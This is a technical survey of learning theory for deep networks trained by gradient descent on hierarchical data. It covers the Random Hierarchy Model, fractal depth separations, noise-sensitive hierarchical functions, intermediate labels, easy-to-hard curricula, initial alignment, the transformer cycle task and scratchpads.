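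The networks also learned the synonyms. To measure this, the researchers exchanged groups for synonyms and compared the resulting change in a layer's activations with the difference in activations between two unrelated inputs. With L = 3 and m = v = C = 8, activations from the second layer onwards became insensitive to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms, and those from the third layer onwards to exchanges one level up. This happened at about the same training set size for all levels. Across models, the insensitivity at the lowest level appeared at around Cm^L examples, just as the test error fell. A single weighted sum generally can't give all synonyms the same output. With m = v = 8, for example, this would impose 56 equations on a filter's 16 weights.

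The evidence about shallow networks is more limited. The researchers tested two-layer networks only on strings of four symbols, with L = s = 2 and m = v = C, and used a looser criterion, a test error below 70% of that from guessing. The number of examples required grew like v⁴, in proportion to the number of possible strings, whereas the formula for deep networks gives v³. This suggests that shallow and deep networks differ, but an experiment at a single string length cannot show that the number of examples required grows exponentially with d.

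Two further experiments show that a deep architecture and hierarchical data are not enough for a network to learn the task. In the first, the rules made every patch at every level equally common in all classes. For example, class 1 might produce aa or bb and class 2 ab or ba, so that the class depends on the parity of two hidden symbols. Convolutional networks with the matching architecture performed close to chance even when trained on more than 90% of all strings, especially when v was above 2. The second experiment used ordinary rules, but the network was very wide and scaled so that its hidden features barely changed during training. Its error did not approach zero even when the training set contained nearly every string.

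### A proof for a deep network

The 2023 calculation shows when the signal becomes detectable, but it covers only one step of gradient descent on one patch. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the entire hierarchy by gradient descent from only strings and labels.

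Their network has L layers. Each layer processes every group of s symbols in the same way:

1. It joins the vectors that represent the s symbols into one vector h and applies a fixed random map, which consists of the cosines and sines of many random weighted sums of h.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix W, the only part of the layer that training changes.
3. It rescales the output so that its entries add up to 1. This output represents one symbol at the next level up.

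Training starts with the layer closest to the input. Gradient descent adjusts W to predict the label from the first patch at that level, without using the layers above. It minimizes the squared loss plus a penalty on large weights. Since everything except W is fixed, this loss is convex and has a single minimum. The layer then stays fixed while the next one trains on new examples.

Ignoring the other patches makes little difference, because the same rules apply at every position. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that, for a single gradient step, averaging over all patches reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor.

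The best prediction from a patch μ is its list of class probabilities,

$$q_\mu=\big(P(\text{label}=\zeta\mid\text{first patch}=\mu)\big)_{\zeta}.$$

Synonyms have the same list, so the layer gives them nearly the same output. In the two-level example, 01 and 20 both become approximately (0.5, 0.5), while 11 and 02 become (1, 0). These vectors serve the same purpose as the names a and b, which the network never recovers.

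### How errors stay under control

Each layer estimates the class probabilities from a finite sample, so the next layer receives slightly wrong inputs. Such errors could grow from one layer to the next. The random map prevents this because the inner product of two mapped vectors is approximately

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ sets the scale of the random sums. Ren and colleagues choose σ much smaller than the distance between vectors for different symbols, but much larger than the errors within one symbol. If two vectors are 5σ apart, their inner product after the map is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If they are 0.1σ apart, it is about 0.995. Different symbols thus become almost perpendicular again, as in the original one-hot code, while different estimates of the same symbol stay close together.

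The accuracy that a layer needs then depends only on the logarithm of the accuracy required in the layer above, so the requirements do not multiply, and each layer only needs enough examples to detect its own signal. At a level ℓ steps below the label, this signal is of order m^(−ℓ/2), which takes about m^ℓ examples to detect. The total is m + m² + … + m^L, and most of it comes from the last term, the number of examples needed for the lowest level.

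### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes unambiguous rules, with v symbols at every level (including the labels) and m rules for each symbol. No possible patch may be much rarer than the others in the first position. At level ℓ, the class probabilities of patches that are not synonyms must differ by at least Km^(−ℓ/2), where K is not too small.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, the network learns to label every string that the rules can generate. Training needs at most m^L times a polynomial in m, v, s, L, 1/K and a few other quantities examples. The network's width and the number of training steps are polynomial in m^L and the same quantities. The theorem therefore covers expressiveness, optimisation and generalisation, but only for this network and training procedure.

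Ren and colleagues also show that random rules very probably satisfy the assumption about class probabilities if m, v and s grow like log d and L grows like log d/log log d. For example, m = v = s = 14 and L = 5 give strings of about 540,000 symbols. In this setting, the additional factors grow more slowly than any power of d, so the bound on the number of examples becomes

$$m^{(1+o(1))L},$$

where o(1) stands for a term that approaches zero as d grows. If m stays fixed while the hierarchy gets deeper, the assumption remains unproved.

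The bound has the same exponent as the 2023 formula but differs in size. For m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 4, the polynomial multiplying m^L contains the factor v²m²sL = 32,768, along with constants and logarithms.

### Three conditions for learning layer by layer

Ren and colleagues base their proof on an informal principle. Training one layer at a time should succeed on hierarchical data if three conditions hold:

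- *Correlation with the output.* The label correlates with the lower-level parts of the data, so the lower layers can learn something before the higher layers have learned anything.
- *Clean signal.* When a lower layer trains to predict the label, it does not overfit the part of the target that belongs to higher levels.
- *Identifiable features.* By fitting its part of the target, a layer also learns features that later layers can reuse.

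In the Random Hierarchy Model, random rules create the correlation. The signal is clean because, once a hidden symbol is known, the choice among its synonyms is independent of the label. A layer therefore cannot use that choice to predict the label, except by chance in a small sample. The features are identifiable because patches that are not synonyms have different class probabilities.

The second condition depends on the learner as well as the data, since limiting what a single layer can compute may prevent it from overfitting. Ren and colleagues also sketch how the three conditions apply to a hierarchical function of independent bits.

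They present the conditions as sufficient but do not claim that they are necessary. They also discuss a 2023 result by Allen-Zhu and Li that suggests the second condition is unnecessary. Allen-Zhu and Li show that deep networks can learn certain compositions of quadratic functions without a clean signal when a specialised algorithm corrects lower-level features while higher layers train. Training one layer at a time fails on an example from the same work.

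### Restrictions on the tree and the training

The designer of the network in the theorem must know the number of levels, the size of the groups and where each group begins. Sentences do not provide this information, since phrases vary in length. The deep fully connected networks of 2023 succeeded without this information, but the theorem does not cover them.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let each symbol expand into either two or three others. After L layers, a string has between 2^L and 3^L symbols, and the learner has to work out which symbols belong together. Three neighbouring symbols might come from one rule, or two might come from one rule and the third from another. Parley and colleagues give an algorithm that infers the rules from correlations between the label and neighbouring pairs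 and triples. Its sample complexity is polynomial in the number of rules and the vocabulary size.

They also trained deep convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and found that the number of examples required matched the algorithm's prediction. This suggests that knowing the tree's shape simplifies the 2026 proof but isn't necessary for learning, although the evidence for networks is experimental. Every branch of these trees still has the same depth.

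The training procedure in the theorem is also unusual, because it trains one layer at a time and uses only the first patch. The 2023 networks, whose layers were trained together on complete strings, needed about Cm^L examples, but there is still no proof for that kind of training.

### The unproved half of the comparison

The theorem establishes only that a deep network can learn from about m^L examples. The claim that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) is still a conjecture, based on a heuristic argument and the experiment with strings of four symbols. Mossel had proved a separation between a class of deep algorithms and a class of shallow ones for a similar family of data. Ren and colleagues point out that his work did not settle how these algorithms relate to networks trained by gradient descent.

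*Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves an exponential separation between ReLU networks of any two adjacent depths. However, the result concerns what networks can represent rather than what they can learn, and its proof relies on inputs that extend exponentially far from the origin. The strings in the Random Hierarchy Model do not extend that far, so the conjecture about them is still open.

The need for about m^L examples is also specific to learning from labels. Korchinski and colleagues analyse an algorithm that groups the visible symbols, predicts the resulting hidden symbols from neighbouring groups, and repeats this at each level. Under assumptions similar to those of Ren and colleagues, it recovers all the levels below the label from about vm³ examples, up to logarithmic factors. This number does not grow with depth because the target of each prediction is always the same number of rules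 away.

With m = v = C = 8, vm³ is 4,096 at any depth, whereas Cm^L is 32,768 for L = 4 and about 134 million for L = 8. The algorithm still needs labelled examples to learn which class each highest-level group belongs to. A network trained with gradient descent on the same kind of prediction showed the same growth in m, with a fitted exponent of about 2.9 for L = 4.

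## Hierarchies that training cannot use, and supervision that helps

Networks can learn the Random Hierarchy Model because its random rules leave the lowest-level patches correlated with the label. Without such correlations, gradient training may fail to learn a hierarchy even if a deep network can easily express it. Additional labels or easier examples can sometimes make up for the missing correlations.

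### Fractals with coarse and fine detail

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied labels that follow a fractal. Their simplest example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for L rounds. This leaves 2^L short intervals. Points in these intervals are labeled +1, and points in the gaps are labeled −1. Each label makes up half of the data.

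A deep network can express this rule by folding the line. The function |x − ½| maps the left and right pieces onto each other, so the next layers can process both at once. A network of width 10 and depth 2L + 1 is enough. A network with one hidden layer of R ReLU units has an output with at most R + 1 straight segments, and each of the 2^L positive intervals needs its own segment. For L = 20, the deep network has 41 layers of width 10, while the shallow one needs about a million units.

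A shallow network can still be accurate if most negative examples lie in the large gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz measure this with the *approximation curve* P(j), which is the accuracy of a classifier that carries out only the first j rounds. If pᵢ is the share of negative examples in the gaps from round i, then

$$P(j)=\frac12+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{j}p_i.$$

Suppose L = 5. If the negative examples are spread evenly over the rounds, the curve rises from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, the curve stays at 50% until the last round. The target function is the same in both cases, and only the input distribution differs.

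Their main theorem concerns the start of training, for a ReLU network of depth t and width R with small random weights and the hinge loss. Take any round j < L with

$$j>\frac{\ln(4tR^2/\delta)}{\ln(3/2)}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, no partial derivative of the average loss exceeds 5(P(j) − ½). If all negative examples lie in the smallest gaps, the gradient is zero and the error is ½.

The pieces that remain after j rounds have total length (2/3)^j, so for large j the points where the network's output bends probably all miss these pieces, and the network is linear on each one. In the finest distribution, each piece left after L − 1 rounds has positive examples in its outer thirds and negative examples in its middle third. Both groups have the same average position, so a linear function has the same average on both, and their contributions to the gradient cancel.

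For example, the theorem applies when L = 50, δ = 0.01, and the network has depth 101 and width 100. This network could fit the data perfectly but almost certainly starts with a zero gradient. However, the intervals are about 10⁻²⁴ wide, which is too narrow for double-precision arithmetic to resolve over most of the line.

A *depth separation* is a case where small deep networks can express something that shallow ones cannot. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call it strong if the error of shallow networks is exponentially close to ½. They prove that on every Cantor distribution with a strong depth separation, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Exact gradient descent cannot leave a point where the gradient is zero. They argue that the loss is so flat that SGD's random steps are very unlikely to reach a good solution, but the theorem bounds only the gradient and error at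 the start. They conjecture that, for any distribution, if shallow networks cannot do better than guessing, gradient training fails on deep networks too.

Their experiments used much coarser fractals. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, using the Adam optimiser for a million steps. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough network of depth 5 had almost no error. As the negative examples moved into finer gaps, the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell sharply. Two fractals built from five copies of themselves showed the same effect, but a Sierpinski triangle, built from three copies, did not show it when the network was wide. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the triangle was easier because five rounds produce relatively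 few pieces (243, compared with 1,024 for the two-dimensional Cantor set).

### Weak approximation by shallow networks

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of the conjecture for a sequence of ±1 targets whose complexity grows with an index L. Let α(L) be a function that grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem makes four assumptions:

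- The inputs are uniform on [0, 1]^d, and d stays fixed as L grows.
- Training uses gradient descent on the exact average hinge loss.
- For weights within a distance of 1/L from the start, the network's output changes at a rate of at most Λ as the weights change. Its derivatives with respect to the weights are at most Λ and change at a rate of at most Λ as the input changes.
- No ReLU network with two hidden layers and width up to 2d·α(L)^d has a loss below 1 − 1/α(L). An output of zero for every input has a loss of 1.

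If the trained network has p weights and the step size is at most 1, then T + 1 steps lower the loss by at most

$$\frac{21\,\Lambda^2\sqrt{dp}\;T^2}{\alpha(L)}.$$

When the number of weights, the number of steps and Λ are all polynomial, this is smaller than any inverse polynomial, so even weak learning fails, regardless of the trained network's depth.

Each coordinate of the early gradient is a correlation between the target and a derivative of the network's output. This derivative changes slowly with the input, so a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If the derivative were noticeably correlated with the target, this shallow network would be too, which contradicts the last assumption. The gradient is therefore small, so the weights hardly move and remain in the region where the argument applies.

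One such target divides the first coordinate into 2^L equal stripes with alternating labels. A network of depth L can compute it by repeated folding. For L = 100, a network of depth 10 and width 10 can lower the loss by at most about 10⁻¹⁴ compared with always outputting zero, and gradient descent cannot learn the target even with a network deep enough to express it.

The theorem allows a shallow network's width to be exponential in d, so only targets that change extremely fast fail the condition. Malach and colleagues attribute the failure of training to this steepness. The smoothness assumption holds for standard random starting weights with differentiable activations. It does not hold for ReLU networks, although Malach and colleagues expect the proof to extend to them. With further assumptions, the theorem also covers noisy gradient descent, but it does not cover SGD on single examples.

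Their second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but only for weak learning by SQ algorithms. An efficient SQ algorithm can weakly learn a class of targets on a given input distribution exactly when some polynomial-size list of fixed features can weakly approximate every target in the class. The features may depend on the class and the distribution, but not on the particular target. Random parities do not meet this condition. Staircase functions meet a version of it because the d single inputs have some correlation with the target, even though fitting the whole staircase with fixed features takes many more examples.

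The hierarchical staircases of Ren, Wang and Lee are also weakly approximable, because even constant-depth networks can fit the terms at the lowest level. Weak approximability guarantees only a small advantage over guessing. Malach and colleagues point out that several well-known functions used to separate networks with one hidden layer from those with two also seem to be weakly approximable with one hidden layer. They leave open whether deeper networks can learn these functions to high accuracy.

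### Composing functions of independent inputs

A hierarchy's signal can also be hard to detect if each level combines independent parts. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, studied trees in which every node applies a function to separate groups of inputs. They measured noise sensitivity by comparing the outputs for an input X and a noisy copy Y. Each entry of Y is copied from X with probability ρ and otherwise redrawn at random. For fair bits and ρ = 0.9, Y differs from X in 5% of its entries on average.

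Suppose that a function of independent bits has a share ε of its variance in products of two or more inputs. If each input has correlation ρ with its noisy copy, the correlation between the two outputs is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\rho+\varepsilon\rho^2.$$

This is smaller than ρ. Each level's outputs are the next level's inputs, so the correlation shrinks at every level and falls exponentially with the number of levels. The functions can differ from node to node and need no special design, as long as none is close to linear.

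The majority vote of three bits, ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃), has ε = ¼ and turns a correlation of ρ into ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. The parity of two bits has ε = 1 and turns ρ into ρ². The table shows how often the final output changes when 5% of the inputs change.

| Levels | Majority of three: inputs | Output changes | Parity of two: inputs | Output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7% | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 243 | 23% | 32 | 48% |
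| 10 | 59,049 | 42% | 1,024 | 50% |

A single majority vote over all 59,049 bits would change only about 14% of the time, so the sensitivity comes from the hierarchy, not the number of inputs.

A noise-sensitive function has little correlation with low-degree polynomials, because a product of k inputs keeps a correlation of ρ^k under noise. Li and Mossel use this to prove lower bounds for *agnostic* learning, in which the labels need not follow any function in the class exactly and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best one. Their class applies a balanced hierarchical function with order log d levels to an unknown selection of d^(1/3) of the d bits. Any SQ algorithm that guarantees an error within a constant below ½ of the best has complexity at least

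$$d^{\,\Omega(\log d/\log\log d)},$$

which grows faster than any polynomial. They prove a similar bound for Gaussian inputs, and another for a function from statistical physics that is not formally a tree. Its inputs are the randomly open or closed sites of a grid, and its label records whether a path of open sites crosses the grid.

These bounds depend on the agnostic setting. In a recursive majority with L levels, each input bit has a correlation of 2^(−L) with the label. At ten levels this is about 0.001, which can be detected with roughly a million clean examples. But the recursive majority is very close to another function g that has no low-degree terms. An adversary can draw noisy labels whose average for each input x is g(x). The recursive majority still predicts almost all of these labels correctly, but no product of a few input bits is correlated with them.

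Li and Mossel give a lower bound on the resources that noisy gradient descent needs to beat guessing when labels are clean. The bound applies to fully connected networks whose starting weights treat all inputs alike, when the data has as many irrelevant inputs as relevant ones. If every node in the hierarchy is uncorrelated with each of its inputs individually, as with parity, the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For recursive majority it grows only polynomially, so it does not rule out successful training.

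Li and Mossel explain why their results are consistent with proofs that gradient descent learns certain hierarchies, such as the proof by Ren and colleagues. The inputs in those hierarchies are not independent, and the signal is above a threshold analogous to the *Kesten–Stigum bound*. For a ±1 signal that passes down a tree with b children per node, each with correlation λ to its parent, the bound is bλ² = 1. Above it, a count of the symbols at the bottom keeps a constant correlation with the symbol at the top, however deep the tree. Recursive majority on independent bits has b = 3 and λ = ½, so bλ² = ¾. No non-linear function of independent bits can reach the bound, because its squared correlations with the individual bits add up to less than 1. If each of three children instead copied its parent with a 10% error rate, λ would be 0.8 and bλ² would be 1.92.

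However, networks can learn some tasks even when the input symbols are independent. Convolutional networks learned the Random Hierarchy Model with m = v = C = 8 and s = 2, where all strings are equally likely and the symbols are therefore independent. The labels in this task are clean, and their correlation with each patch shrinks only polynomially with the string length.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

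If the final label does not reveal the lower levels, the training data can include labels for them. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considers examples that each have J yes-or-no labels. An image of a tree might have the labels "dark region", "curved line" and "leaf". Some labels are simple functions of the input, and the others are simple functions of simpler labels. The learning algorithm is given the number of levels, but not which labels belong to which level.

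A simple function here is a *polynomial threshold function*, the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K. Formally, a label f(x) = ±1 qualifies if some polynomial p satisfies

$$p(x)\,f(x)\ge 1\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

and the squares of its coefficients add up to at most M². Any function of K bits satisfies this with M = 1.

The learner is a *residual network*, in which every layer adds a correction to the output of the layer below:

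$$h_{k+1}=h_k+W_k\,\sigma(V_k h_k+b_k).$$

Here V_k and b_k are random and fixed, and W_k starts at zero, so untrained layers leave their input unchanged. Training adjusts one W_k at a time to predict all J labels, and each of these steps is a convex problem.

The first layer learns the labels at the lowest level, but it outputs real numbers such as 0.5 instead of exact labels. The next level needs more than correct signs, so further layers sharpen these outputs. For example, they can approximate 1.5z − 0.5z³, which, applied repeatedly, takes 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Once the outputs are close enough to ±1, another layer can learn the labels at the next level.

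Daniely proves that the number of examples, the network's size and the running time are all polynomial in J, d, M and 1/ε when K is fixed, where ε is the allowed error on new examples. The theorem therefore covers expressiveness, optimisation and generalisation for this training procedure. Its constants are very large. For J = 100, K = 2 and M = 1, the general form of the bound requires about 3 million layers per level even with a million examples, although hierarchies that tolerate larger errors in the lower labels need fewer layers.

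These hierarchies can be as deep as any efficient computation. For any polynomial-size circuit, one can make the output of every gate a label. Each gate is a function of a few earlier gates, so the network can learn the gates in order, ending with the circuit's output. According to Daniely, logarithmic-depth circuits could compute all the models in earlier theorems of this type.

Parity shows how much the additional labels help. For the subset {3, 8, 20}, the labels could be the individual inputs, the partial product x₃x₈, and the full product x₃x₈x₂₀. Each product multiplies two simpler labels. The same construction works for subsets of any size, including those for which gradient training from the final label alone fails. The additional labels add the partial products to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, without changing the inputs or the target.

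Daniely also asks whether a human teacher could provide suitable labels without knowing how their own brain works. In the "brain dump" model, the brain is a circuit with r layers of d neurons, and each neuron depends on K neurons in the layer below. The teacher cannot report individual neurons. Each additional label is instead a majority vote of k randomly chosen neurons from one layer, some with their signs reversed. If the number of such labels per layer grows somewhat faster than

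$$k^2\,d\,\log|\mathcal X|,$$

where |𝒳| is the number of possible inputs, the labels very probably form a hierarchy that the network can learn. This works because many overlapping votes together determine the individual neurons. With d = 100, k = 5 and all bit strings possible, the formula gives about 170,000 labels per layer, so the teacher has to provide far more labels than there are neurons.

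The main restriction is that every training example must come with all its labels. In ordinary data sets, a photograph may have the label "dog" but not "animal", "fur" or "curved line". Daniely states that other efficient algorithms can learn these hierarchies when each example comes with only one of its positive labels, but there is no proof for gradient training of networks. The theorem also relies on layerwise training and an unusual loss. Daniely argues that the internet contains so many labels, from simple to complex, that they probably form a hierarchy, but leaves testing this on real data to future work.

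### Easy examples alongside hard ones

Simpler versions of a task can have a similar effect to intermediate labels. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) studies questions that require several steps. In one example, the model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked what day John plays. To answer, it must already know that a quarterback plays football and combine that with the facts in the text.

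In the formal task, each step rearranges N items. The input contains k random permutations σ₁, …, σ_k and a starting item x. Another k permutations π₁, …, π_k are the same for all examples, and the learner has to discover them. The target is

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=\sigma_k\big(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots)\big).$$

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this by combining single steps into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on. But with only k-step examples, any SQ algorithm needs at least N^(Ω(k)) queries or a tolerance of at most N^(−Ω(k)). Under the usual estimate that n examples give a tolerance of about 1/√n, the running time or the number of examples must be exponential in k. With unlimited computing time, about kN log N examples would be enough.

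A single step is easy to learn. For a given x, the learner can compare the answer σ₁(π₁(x)) with σ₁(a) for each of the N candidates a, and only the correct candidate always matches. With many steps, the later permutations scramble the result of the first, so a correct guess about one step has almost no correlation with the final answer until the learner also knows the other steps. This resembles parity, where partial products are uncorrelated with the label.

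Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent succeeds if the data also contain compositions of 1, 2, 4, … steps, starting from any position in the sequence. About k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial in k and N, but it is about 10¹³ for N = 10 and k = 64. The first layer learns the hidden permutations from single-step examples, and each later layer learns to join two compositions computed by the layer below.

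The same bound holds when training uses all lengths at once instead of in order of difficulty, because a layer receives almost no gradient until the layer below it has learned its part. The model therefore still learns the easier lengths first. In this version, the loss sums the errors for all lengths on each input, which is similar to Daniely's requirement that every example come with all its labels.

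In experiments with N = 5, networks that followed the two procedures learned compositions of 16 and 8 steps. The researchers also trained a more standard transformer on four-step compositions with Adam. It succeeded with 100,000 examples of one, two and four steps, but failed with four-step examples alone.

The theorems simplify the transformer by fixing its value matrices, which determine what information each position passes on, at a suitable setting. Wang and colleagues show that if these matrices started at zero, their average gradient would vanish, so learning them would require a different starting point or different data. The fixed matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, and the lower bound applies to SQ algorithms regardless of architecture. Whether an SQ algorithm can efficiently learn the k-step target therefore depends on which other examples the training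 distribution contains, so a condition on the target alone cannot determine it.

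## Signals that must be detectable early in training

Gradient training fails on large parities, fine fractals and long compositions for much the same reason. At the start, nothing the network computes has a detectable correlation with the label, so the first gradients contain almost no information about the target. The proofs so far derived this from a formula for the target, but researchers have also looked for measures of the early signal that do not require a formula.

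### Initial alignment

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, compare the target f with the units of an untrained network. If N_v(x; θ) is the output of unit v with random starting weights θ, the *initial alignment* is

$$\max_v\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,N_v(x;\theta)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The inner average is the correlation between the unit and the target, and the outer average is over the starting weights. Anyone with labelled examples can estimate both by repeatedly drawing starting weights. The alignment is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial in d.

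Their theorem concerns ±1 targets on d uniformly random bits. It assumes that the target has negligible alignment with a single unit whose weights start as Gaussians with variance 1/d. The unit's activation can be the ReLU, the sign function or one of many others, but not a polynomial. If irrelevant inputs are added to bring the total to d^(1+ε), for any constant ε > 0, noisy gradient descent cannot even weakly learn the target in polynomially many steps on any fully connected network of polynomial size. This holds for any depth, any activation and starting weights drawn independently from any one distribution. The limit is on optimisation, since such a network may well be able to express the target.

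The proof has three steps:

1. The alignment of a function is a weighted sum of the alignments of its Fourier–Walsh terms, with the squared coefficients as weights. A product of k inputs has an alignment of at least order d^(−(k+1)). If the total is negligible, the target must therefore consist almost entirely of products of many inputs.
2. The starting weights treat all inputs alike. A network that learns the target would also learn every version of it with the inputs in a different order.
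3. These versions are almost uncorrelated, because a random reordering usually moves some of a large product's inputs to positions that were irrelevant before. With 100 original inputs out of 1,000, a product of 20 inputs stays within the original 100 with probability below 10⁻²⁰. The gradient then barely depends on which version produced the labels, as with random parities.

A noticeable alignment means only that some unit is weakly correlated with the label before training. It does not guarantee learning, because on a fixed distribution weak learning need not lead to strong learning.

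In experiments with d = 100, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on three targets: the majority vote of all inputs, a product of three inputs, and the sign of the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₉. The product and the staircase had about a twentieth of the majority vote's alignment, and the network did not learn them well. This supports alignment as a rough guide to difficulty, but the theorem implies neither failure, because the alignment of a product of three inputs shrinks only polynomially and the staircase label equals x₁ on about 64% of inputs.

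### The product of all inputs

The proof needs the irrelevant inputs. Without them, the target is the product of all d inputs, or *full parity*, which doesn't change when the inputs are reordered, so there is no family of uncorrelated versions to make learning hard.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* therefore replaces initial alignment with *gradient alignment*, the average squared distance between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for coin-flip labels. The theorem covers any input distribution and any network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units. It assumes independent starting weights with a Gaussian component, symmetric around zero, and training that maximises the correlation between output and label. Suppose the gradient alignment is at most ε at the start, and stays so when Gaussian noise perturbs the weights by as much as training could. After T steps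 of gradient descent with noise level τ, the accuracy is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{T\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2\tau}.$$

With ε = 10⁻²⁰, τ = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, this is 50.05%. The proof compares training on the real labels with training on coin-flip labels. If the gradients of the two runs differ by much less than the noise, nobody can tell the resulting networks apart.

For full parity, the gradient alignment is exponentially small in two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, so these networks stay at chance. Networks can learn full parity when their starting weights are all +1 or −1, because the sum w·x then determines how many of the products wᵢxᵢ equal −1, and therefore the product of all the inputs up to a fixed sign. One gradient step on the output weights is enough with about d² units and a clipped ReLU.

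This success is sensitive to the choice of weights. In experiments with d = 50, adding Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights lowered accuracy, and setting some weights to zero or drawing them from ±1 and ±2 made training fail. The data distribution is the same in all these runs, so no measure of the data alone can predict the result for every network.

### Globality and the cycle task

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, nevertheless propose a measure of the data alone, for transformers with a standard random start. The *globality degree* of a distribution is the smallest k for which some fixed set S of k input positions satisfies

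$$I\big(X_S,\hat P_X;\,Y\big)\ge d^{-c}$$

for a constant c. Here X_S contains the tokens at those positions, P̂_X records how often each token occurs in the whole input, Y is the label, and I is mutual information. The counts are included because attention can easily average over all tokens. The parity of k bits has globality degree k if k is at most d/2, since any k − 1 bits reveal nothing about the label and the counts do not help.

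The main example is the *cycle task*. Each input lists, in random order, the directed edges of a graph with 2ℓ vertices and specifies two vertices, u and v. In half of the examples, the graph is a single cycle with u and v at opposite points. In the other half, it is two separate cycles of length ℓ, one through u and one through v. The label indicates whether a path connects u and v.

No set of ℓ − 1 edges gives any information about the label. Following the arrows from u and from v produces two chains of ℓ edges each. If there are two cycles, each chain returns to its own start, and if there is one, each chain ends at the other's start. Pairing the edges of the two chains by position gives ℓ pairs, so any set of ℓ − 1 edges misses at least one pair entirely. Swapping the targets of the two edges in that pair turns two cycles into one, or one into two, without changing any edge in the set.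 The edges in the set are therefore equally likely under both labels. Token counts do not help, because every vertex has one incoming and one outgoing edge. The globality degree is thus at least ℓ.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues conjecture that a regular transformer can weakly learn a distribution efficiently if and only if the distribution's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. A regular transformer has polynomial size, attends in both directions, and starts with Gaussian weights and positional encodings. The conjecture excludes distributions in which a few inputs are so common that memorising them is enough. The claim that a constant degree is sufficient also assumes a fixed number of token types.

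They prove only the negative half, and only for a variant of the cycle task in which the graph is either one cycle of length 3ℓ or three cycles of length ℓ, and the vertex names reveal each vertex's distance from one of three marked vertices. The theorem covers gradient descent on the exact average loss with limited precision or added noise, and with polynomial settings. To prove it, they again use many nearly uncorrelated targets, this time built by exchanging blocks of the input in ways that leave the input distribution unchanged.

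The evidence for the original cycle task is experimental. The researchers trained transformers in the style of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, using 512 new graphs at every step. The number of steps needed for 95% accuracy rose steeply with ℓ. The smallest model failed for ℓ ≥ 7 within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs, even though the graphs at ℓ = 7 have only 14 edges. The cycles tested are too short to show whether the number of steps grows exponentially or as a high power of ℓ.

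The same question can be much easier on other graphs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues also trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, where connected pairs were between one and four steps apart. It reached about 80% accuracy, but so does a crude rule that answers "not connected" if no edge leaves the first vertex or none enters the second. On test graphs of the same size made up entirely of cycles, where this rule is useless, the transformer answered "connected" every time and scored 50%. Its accuracy on random graphs came from a local signal, not from following paths.

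Adding easier examples also creates a local signal. A transformer trained on an equal mix of cycle lengths from 2 to 7 began to learn length 7 within 30,000 steps. This fits the earlier results on compositions, where shorter examples gave the lower layers something to learn.

### Scratchpads

A *scratchpad* is a series of intermediate results that a model writes before its answer. If the training data include the correct intermediate results, each becomes a separate target with its own globality degree. For the parity of k bits, the scratchpad can contain the running products, like the partial products that served as extra labels in Daniely's hierarchies. Each product depends on at most two earlier tokens, so the globality degree falls from k to 2.

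For the cycle task, the scratchpad can list the vertices on the path from u until it reaches v or returns to u. The current vertex and the two ends of the first edge in the input are enough to predict the next vertex slightly better than chance, because that edge runs from the current vertex to the next one with probability 1/(2ℓ). Since these are three tokens, the globality degree is 3 for any cycle length. In experiments, a transformer learned the task easily with this scratchpad.

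The scratchpad does not help in this way if training scores only the final answer. The model has more memory and computing time, but training can reinforce a scratchpad token only if it improves the answer, and at the start no token improves it detectably. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues extend their theorem to this case for the variant with three cycles. The theorem assumes random starting weights, whereas a pretrained model that sometimes writes useful steps would begin with a signal that training could amplify.

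Correct intermediate steps do not guarantee that the learned procedure works on longer problems. After training on paths of 6 steps, the transformer failed on paths of 12. It succeeded when it received only the question and its latest step, which made every step the same task. With a similar design, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

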